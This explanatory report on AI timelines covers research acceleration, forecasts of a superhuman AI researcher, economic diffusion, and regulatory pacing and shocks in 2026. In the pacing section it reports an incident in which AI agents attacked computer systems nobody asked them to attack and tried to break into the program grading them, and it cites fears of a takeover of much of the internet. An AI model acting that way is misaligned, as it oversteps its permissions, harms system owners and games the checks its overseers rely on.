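If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra estimates the size of this effect in three steps:

1. If only algorithmic progress has sped up, it must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the growth of effective compute. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
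2. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of this figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI must help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months, the required speed-up may be about tenfold.

A tenfold speed-up is much more useful than ten times as many staff, because people in a larger staff get in one another's way. Cotra compares such a speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic staff informally report that they work about twelve times faster.

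This is hard to reconcile with Kwa's estimate of about 2.5-fold for the spring. If the gain above 1 doubled every five months, as Daniel Kokotajlo has estimated for coding, 2.5-fold in May would have become only about fourfold by late October. Either AI's help grew much faster than that, or AI helped a lot with work other than coding, or METR's estimate of the acceleration or of AI's share in it is too high. Self-reports can't settle this, because developers in METR's experiment judged their own speed so badly.

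*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the estimate of AI's share of that acceleration is too high. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute for training a finished model. Under Greenblatt's formula, if labour and experiment compute rose by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share falls below half.

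The argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and METR may have seen what it actually did. The answer also depends partly on what counts as a cause, since Anthropic might not have bought the extra compute if AI hadn't made it worth having. The distinction between AI labour and experiment compute still matters for AI timelines, because AI labour can keep growing as algorithms improve, while experiment compute depends on a chip supply that may grow much more slowly after 2028.

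### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model uses the research feedback loop to forecast AI progress in three stages. The first predicts when AI will automate coding, adjusting METR's time horizon trend for changes in compute and for AI's own contribution to AI development. The second predicts how long AI will then take to match the best human researchers in research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This marks the milestone of a superhuman AI researcher. The third stage predicts how fast such researchers would improve AI further.

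Automated coding alone can't sustain acceleration in this model, because the project runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest scenarios come from better research taste, which gets more progress out of each experiment. With Lifland's median settings, if taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of AI's contribution would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, though, the doublings got faster.

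The model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The earlier model implicitly assumed that doubling research effort would always double the rate of progress, which amounts to setting β to zero. Correcting this and lowering the estimate of how much early AI would help added about two years to the forecast, and including compute for experiments added about one more.

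In 2026, the forecasts moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. The table gives the median dates for an automated coder.

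| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that avoids guessing which time horizon an automated coder needs. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is 2, that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Methods based on time horizons and on revenue gave similar dates.

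METR's assessment changed the forecasts much more. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress happen about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. This roughly matches METR's figures, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Using several methods, they now all expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much.

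| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of AI's help exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |

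Most of these methods don't assume further acceleration from AI. The straight-line projection reaches 2027 by continuing the recent pace, so that date doesn't require λ to exceed β. Those exponents matter much more for how quickly AI would improve after the milestone.

The methods are less independent than they appear in the table. Nearly all use data from Anthropic or reports by its staff, and Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as their biggest source. If Anthropic's staff and models overrate what AI does, the projections of AI's help and of automated research would all be too early.

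Keeping only the simulations that match METR's result also treats that result as certain. A forecaster who gave it a 4% chance beforehand should ask whether the measurement is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that METR had an 80% chance of reporting a figure this high if it was true and a 10% chance if it was false. The forecaster should then give it a 25% probability of being true. Someone who already expected rapid acceleration, as Mowshowitz did, should end up far more confident in the result. Lifland and colleagues couldn't settle on why their model had been wrong. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

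Research taste is probably the weakest link. AECI mostly covers well-specified tasks, and doing those well is far from being able to choose what a company with billions of dollars of chips should try next. The models failed to design useful tests for METR, which suggests they still lack some of this skill.

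## From capable AI to a transformed economy

A new AI capability changes the economy only once people use it on a large scale, which could take years or decades. Much of the disagreement between economists and AI forecasters is about how long this delay will be.

### Two dates

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the delay into stages. After researchers develop a capability, companies have to turn it into products. People then have to learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws have to change to make the most of them.

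Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use the electric factory to show how long the last stage can take. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their factories around many small motors.

If AI can do all office work by 2030 and the later stages take another fifteen years, the economy would be transformed in about 2045. Faster progress in AI would bring the 2030 date forward, but it wouldn't necessarily shorten the later stages.

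### Why the slowest task matters most

Suppose a firm fits kitchens, and each kitchen takes 90 hours of design and paperwork and 10 hours of installation. With 100 hours of labour a week, the firm completes one kitchen a week. AI then makes the design and paperwork instant. If all the designers become installers, the firm can complete ten kitchens a week. Further improvements to the AI's design and paperwork would add nothing, because each kitchen still takes 10 hours to install. If the designers can't learn to install kitchens, output stays at one kitchen a week, because the firm still has only 10 hours of installation labour.

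Economists call tasks like installation weak links. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build a model of the whole economy on this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). If machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes, then:

gain in output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of the economy's costs. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as in the kitchen example. When σ is 1 or more, no task is essential, and infinite productivity at even one task would make output infinite. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

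| Work that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (about a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% of the economy | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

With Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, perfectly automating everything a remote worker can do would raise output by less than a fifth. This seems surprisingly low, partly because the formula leaves the displaced workers idle. If they and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the exponent would become 1 ÷ (1 − σ) and the gain would be about 78%. The actual gain is probably in between, since some accountants could become electricians, but not quickly.

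In the model, automation raises output, some of the extra output pays for research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in US private business have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If AI continues this pattern, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

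These estimates, including the dates, depend on how quickly industries automated tasks in the past, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1. The weak-link argument doesn't depend on that measurement.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that Jones expects AI's abilities to keep growing very rapidly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its dangers forward. For example, someone using AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one link.

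### The dispute about the last tasks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to weak links. Both agree about what happens if no weak links remain. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the economic models and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then build more machines.

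Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger thinks AI will be more general than Jones assumes. Past machines each took over a few tasks, so there were always others that nobody had built a machine to do. An AI that can learn almost any job would remove many weak links at once.

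This is a good objection to projecting the historical rate of automation, but it applies mainly to work done on a computer. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may need people for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring an old building and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. If tasks like these made up 5% of the economy and machines did everything else infinitely well, output would rise only 3.6-fold with a σ of 0.3. Many people would still call that a transformation.

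### Slow diffusion and the replies to it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will affect society slowly even if its abilities keep improving quickly. They reason that benefits and risks come from using AI, not from developing it, and that the main obstacles to using it lie outside the technology, in regulation, legal liability, habits and organisational structure. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. More capable AI doesn't remove such obstacles, so they expect its effects to take decades.

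They also distinguish access to AI from use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but a year later it apparently had only 200 million.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. Hospitals have been slow to adopt specialised AI for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. People can consult a general AI much as they would a colleague, without a new computer system or a training course.

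AI could also spread without the slow redesign of existing firms. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories before they could benefit from electricity. A new company staffed mostly by AI could start with a suitable structure and sell finished accounts or software to customers who never use the AI. Older firms would then have to adapt or lose business. This is probably the best reply to the factory example, though a new company would still need licences, customers' trust and someone to take legal responsibility for mistakes.

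The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military. An AI company can use its own model the day it is ready, so slow adoption by hospitals is no obstacle to a superhuman AI researcher. The speed of adoption across the economy matters much more for when most people's work or income changes.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises about capability in 2025 was that AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI. METR's assessment of Anthropic weakens this premise by suggesting the feedback loop has begun sooner than they expected, although people still direct the research. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

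Their premise about diffusion has not been refuted. They said in advance that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it, and AI's hundreds of mathematical proofs are little evidence of how quickly a hospital can change its procedures.

### Erdil's multi-decade case

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, predicted that AI would take about 20 years to automate all remote work, with a 30% chance that this would happen within ten. He expects explosive growth eventually, but he puts full automation that far off because he thinks AI still lacks important abilities and that growth needs many inputs at once.

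Erdil's argument about abilities starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as seeing and moving, are often hard for machines. Human brains have been evolving to do these tasks for far longer than they have been doing arithmetic. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil estimated their advantage at about a thousandfold for translation and less than tenfold for tasks such as researching a report online. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on harder work. AI would then need roughly as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaced, and it might take about 20 years for the world to have enough.

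Erdil argues that research is limited by real-world data as well as by compute for experiments. Much faster progress would also need more chips, power stations and factories, which an economy can supply only after AI has automated much of it. He therefore thinks that rapid growth would result from broad automation, and that forecasters shouldn't use it to justify an early date for automation.

Erdil checked his date against revenue. He estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide for work they could do remotely, and took this as the revenue AI would have to reach. Nvidia's sales, extended at their average growth rate, would reach that level in seven or eight years. But few industries keep growing that fast. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then grew about a tenth as fast after the dotcom crash. He therefore favoured a curve whose growth rate falls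 by about 30% with each doubling.

Revenue has since grown much faster than this caution suggested. The table starts from the $100 billion in combined annual revenue that Todd reports for OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, and its first row assumes that revenue keeps growing at the 2026 pace. The table also includes a lower target of $2 trillion, because AI that did all remote work for a tenth of present wages would never earn $20 trillion from it.

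| How revenue grows | Years to $2 trillion | Years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5-fold a year | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Threefold a year | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Erdil's slowdown, with each doubling taking 1.4 times as long as the last | 3.5 | 14 |

With Erdil's own target and slowdown, the date is now about 2040, close to his original 2045. The lower target brings it forward to about 2030. The date depends as much on the price of AI's work as on how fast AI revenue grows, and revenue can also rise without AI fully automating any job.

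Another of Erdil's premises looks weaker. He noted that AI earned only about $10,000 a year per top-end chip, roughly the world's average output per person, and saw no reason to expect a dramatic increase until AI had automated the whole economy. The leading companies' revenue has since grown much faster than the world's AI compute, so revenue per unit of compute has probably risen by more than half each year. His argument about factories and power stations remains strong, because software companies have earned most of this money without any new kind of physical work.

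### Robots

Robots would have to do most of the physical tasks that remain. The AI Futures Project accepts that automating these tasks faces more barriers than automating office work, but expects AI to help by designing robots and dealing with bureaucracy. Self-driving cars are a reason for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that they took more than two decades to develop, because a car that learns from its mistakes on a public road may kill someone. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently as people wouldn't need decades of data.

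Even if robot software were perfect, companies would still have to build the robots. Suppose factories built 100,000 capable robots in the first year and doubled production every year. They would take ten years to build 100 million in total, or seven if production tripled every year. AI could shorten this by designing robots that are easier to make, but each new factory would still need land, metal, motors and electricity.

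### Nordhaus's tests

In a 2021 paper, the Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in economic data that growth was about to explode. He reasoned that if machines were taking over production, productivity and wages should grow faster each year. The owners of capital (machines, buildings and software) should also receive a rising share of income, and information technology should make up a growing share of that capital.

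*Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, reports that productivity and wage growth were slowing and that the stock of capital was falling relative to output. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would take roughly a century to get close to 100%. Information technology's share of capital was also rising, but would need more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that an economic singularity was not near.

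Nordhaus's data came from before the recent advances in AI. Even with new data, his tests would be better at showing that a transformation has not yet begun than at showing that it won't begin soon. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth looks almost the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or always leave 3% of tasks to people. In another version, growth accelerates while capital's share of income stays at about 36%, so one of Nordhaus's main tests would miss the acceleration it was meant to detect.

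The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows indicators based on his. The lab warns that even positive readings would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

### Use, jobs and output

AI use has spread faster than forecasters expected, but from a low base. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites estimates that usage rose from about 30% at the end of 2024 to 36% a year later, and that only about 13% of working-age adults used AI every day. The share of working hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. According to Todd, most forecasters had expected AI to assist with only 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025.

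These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between having access to AI and relying on it. The rapid growth in revenue fits their view less well. Much of the new revenue probably came from existing users who began giving AI longer and more expensive tasks, such as writing software.

Todd reports no large effect on total employment or GDP by October 2026, though young workers may be an exception. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel, 2026) describes a Stanford study which found that the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations was stable. AI could explain this if it does the simple tasks that companies used to give beginners, but technology companies also cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

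Automating part of a job doesn't necessarily reduce employment. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. But reading scans was only part of their work, and there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more.

The evidence on productivity is disputed. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies had finished reorganising and were starting to benefit from AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the recent figures resemble those from 2009 more than those from the computer boom of the 1990s. In the late 1990s, output grew by about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%. After the 2009 crisis, measured productivity rose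 mainly because employers cut working hours faster than output fell.

A rough calculation suggests that AI can explain only part of a doubling in US productivity growth. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study whose estimates imply that people are about 25% more productive during the hours they use AI. The share of working hours in which people use AI rose by 1.6 percentage points between late 2024 and mid-2025, and a rise of that size adds about 0.4% to output. US productivity usually grows by 1% to 2% a year, so doubling that rate would mean adding at least one percentage point.

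### The cost of AI against human pay

An employer will replace a worker with AI only if the AI costs less for the same result. In July 2026 METR compared human and AI costs on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training program very fast, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. It then gave AI agents budgets of more than $10,000 to work on the problem.

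The AI agents gave better value than people at first but soon ran out of useful ideas. People became better value once the budget passed a threshold between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made significant ones. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to expensive chips. METR expects that a better setup would cut costs but probably not increase the largest improvement the agents could find.

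This result supports Erdil's view that AI's cost advantage shrinks on hard, open-ended work, but it covers only one problem and AI working alone. In a separate survey in early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI's help. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording, although the median worker reported working three times as fast. METR suspects that people spend some of the time they save on less important extra tasks, such as making an unnecessary interactive chart.

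Even those figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know how badly developers in its 2025 experiment misjudged their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also checked the public work of two people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value and concluded that both were exaggerating.

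## Regulation, deliberate slowing and outside shocks

Governments and AI companies can deliberately slow AI development, and a war, a financial crash or an accident could also slow it. Many AI timelines leave out these possibilities. In 2026, deliberate measures delayed particular models by weeks or a few months, and affected public release more than development. A binding law or a war over Taiwan could cause a much longer delay.

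### From a conditional forecast to an actual date

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Making the forecast conditional is sensible because the trends behind it come from years in which nobody slowed AI much and can't show what a slowdown would do. Legislators deciding whether to slow AI also need a conditional forecast, because it describes what will probably happen if they don't.

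A student choosing a career or a company planning a power station needs a forecast of the actual date, which has to allow for a possible slowdown. The table shows how to do this with an invented forecast. It averages the chances with and without a slowdown, giving the slowdown a weight of 30% because the forecaster thinks it is that likely.

| Milestone arrives by the end of | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown | Overall |
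|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% | 15% | 47% |
| 2028 | 75% | 35% | 63% |
| 2030 | 85% | 65% | 79% |

The median moves from 2027 to 2028. By 2030 the overall figure is only six points below the conditional one, because this forecaster expects a slowdown to delay the milestone rather than prevent it.

The 30% has to be the chance of a slowdown that starts before the milestone, since a law passed in 2029 can't delay something that happened in 2027. Very fast progress leaves less time to pass a law but gives people more reason to want one.

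### Whether anyone can stop a technology

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation can change which direction that is. He rejects the claim that nobody can stop AI, which usually means that somebody, somewhere, will build it. Several past technologies have developed in the way he describes.

US orders for nuclear reactors collapsed in the 1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 then led to stricter rules, and regulators approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. France kept building, and nuclear power came to supply around 70% of its electricity. American power companies could burn coal or gas instead, so they lost little by abandoning reactors. An AI company that stopped developing AI would have no comparable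 substitute to sell. But AI data centres, like reactors, are large and use a lot of power, so inspectors could find them.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. Scottish scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, and dozens of countries then banned cloning to produce a baby. Nobody has shown that a cloned human exists, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. However, few people want a clone, and the method is unreliable. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Banning human cloning also doesn't make a country give up wealth or military power, whereas many governments believe they would lose both by falling behind in AI.

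Supersonic passenger flight failed mostly for commercial reasons, since slower planes did the same job for much less money. Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the US banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the noise. Britain and France built Concorde, but only their own national airlines bought it, and it last carried passengers in 2003. Air forces had a stronger reason to want speed and kept flying supersonic jets.

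The closest precedent for slowing AI is probably a pause in genetic engineering. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and about seven months later scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. The biologists had far less money at stake than AI companies do. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models, no leading company stopped.

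These cases don't support the claim that technology is unstoppable, but they also give little reason to expect a long halt to AI. Restraint lasted where people had a good substitute for the technology or little to gain from it. A short pause with an agreed condition for ending it looks more achievable.

### Delays to public release in 2026

The US government intervened most directly in June. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit sales of sensitive goods abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The action concerned finished models, so it probably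 had little effect on development, but it showed that the government can act within days even without a licensing law.

In September, OpenAI chose to drop its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned.

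OpenAI may also have delayed development. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The pause probably did little harm to OpenAI's competitive position, since GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index two months later.

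### Amodei's call to slow development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

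He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and companies set common limits, and that the US try to coordinate with China. He uses "pacing" to mean leaving enough time for safety work without halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk. He believes a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

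The White House responded with a milder agreement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies promise "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving it legal force. The accord sets no limit on training and no waiting period before release, so for now it delays neither. Its main effect on timelines might come later, if audits find problems serious enough to make a company stop.

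Anthropic then took some steps alone. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical staff were moving from building more capable models to safety work. The delay to development is real but limited. It applies to pretraining and not to all of Anthropic's research, as *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out.

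Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The post also reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

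The waiting period costs less than its length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research speed s times what it was with the old one:

delay = waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

If a new model would make research 10% faster, waiting 14 days sets research back about 1.3 days, and waiting 90 days sets it back about eight. If the model would make research 50% faster, the delays are about five days and 30 days. The rule therefore matters most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is when Amodei most wants to slow things down. But a 14-day wait hardly affects an AI timeline.

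### Shared limits on capability

When Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses in November, he also proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss. They would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

A limit of this kind delays development only if AI reaches it before the safety work is ready:

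delay = date of the safety milestone − date AI reaches the limit

The proposal causes no delay if the safety milestone comes first. Suppose the limit were a loss of 0.70 and companies had adequate monitoring tools by early 2028. OpenAI would have to wait about nine months if it reached 0.70 in spring 2027, as its recent pace suggests, but not at all if it got there later in 2028. Nobody has agreed on a limit yet, so the proposal has had no effect on development or release.

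Comparing companies would be difficult because, as Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per piece. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits it into 100 pieces and the other into 130, their losses per piece are 1.0 and 0.77, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would avoid this problem.

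Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear to be well short of the perplexity limit. They still think that refusing for a few months to train models with lower loss would be useful, though less useful than other ways of slowing AI.

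Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The large gains from reinforcement learning since 2024 make this a serious objection to limiting only loss. Amodei prefers a law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

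Another approach is to limit the compute companies use to make AI more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work the limit would cover. Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel their research as safety or product work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather cover some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds AI up. The simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but this would also limit safety research.

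### Voters, Congress and China

Most Americans would probably welcome a slowdown. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Public opinion delays AI only if it changes a law or a company's plans. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that US legislation has largely stalled but that Democrats, who are more willing to regulate AI, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. President Trump could still veto their bills. A strict federal law therefore seems unlikely to come in time to affect a 2027 milestone, though one that affects a 2030 milestone is much easier to imagine.

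The executive branch could act sooner. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could require US companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. Its simplest option is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, including models used only internally. The June action against Anthropic makes it more believable that the government could move this quickly, but an administration that has promised not to "stifle" AI is unlikely to require a slowdown without a new crisis.

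Competition with China is the usual argument against slowing down. An AI timeline concerns the first system anywhere to reach a milestone, so a slowdown in one country can delay the milestone only until another country reaches it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China were on track to reach a milestone nine months after the US, a three-year American slowdown would delay the world's first such system by only nine months.

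This calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their pace. They might slow down if they depend on copying American methods, or if the two governments reached an agreement. So far the governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't limit training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that America's lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the US can protect it by other means, such as controls on chip exports. This is a good argument for a delay of some months, but not of several years.

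### Wars, crashes and other shocks

Forecasters usually express the risk of a shock as a chance per year. To get the chance of at least one shock over several years, they calculate the chance of avoiding it every year and subtract that from 1:

chance over n years = 1 − (1 − annual chance)ⁿ

If the chance of a shock is 5% a year, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

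| Annual chance | Over 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 54% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 79% |

A 5% annual risk of a shock barely matters if a milestone is expected next year, but over 15 years it makes a shock more likely than not. The formula assumes a constant annual risk, which is doubtful for AI accidents because companies keep giving AI more power to act. Shocks are also connected. A war over Taiwan would probably cause a financial crash too, so adding the separate risks would count some years twice.

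A war over Taiwan would probably do the most damage. TSMC makes most of its leading AI chips there, although it also has a factory in Arizona. At recent growth rates, effective compute takes 2.8 years to grow a thousandfold. If the supply of new chips stopped and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it would take 6.3 years, or longer if researchers ran short of compute for experiments.

But war can also speed up a technology. The United States tested an atomic bomb within three years of setting up the Manhattan Project in 1942. A government at war might put the country's AI chips into a single project. If five companies each owned a fifth of the chips, pooling them would give the project five times the compute of any one company, which is more than a year's growth at the recent rate.

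A financial crash would mainly stop companies from building new data centres. Surviving companies would keep their chips, and bankrupt ones would sell theirs cheaply. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, internet companies bought cheap access to fibre-optic cables that others had laid during the boom. A crash could therefore slow the largest projects for several years while making research cheaper for smaller groups.

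A pandemic would probably matter less, unless it was much deadlier than Covid-19. Covid-19 disrupted chip supplies, but AI researchers could work from home, and OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. Demand for online services also rose.

The effect of a serious AI accident is the hardest to predict. The Three Mile Island accident led to much stricter nuclear rules, although its radiation caused no known deaths. The AI hacking incidents of 2026 did less damage than Amodei fears from a future incident. They helped persuade companies to delay some work but have not led to a strict federal law. An accident that killed people or shut down a city's power might quickly lead to one. It could also convince governments that they need better AI to defend themselves, particularly if they blamed an enemy for the accident.

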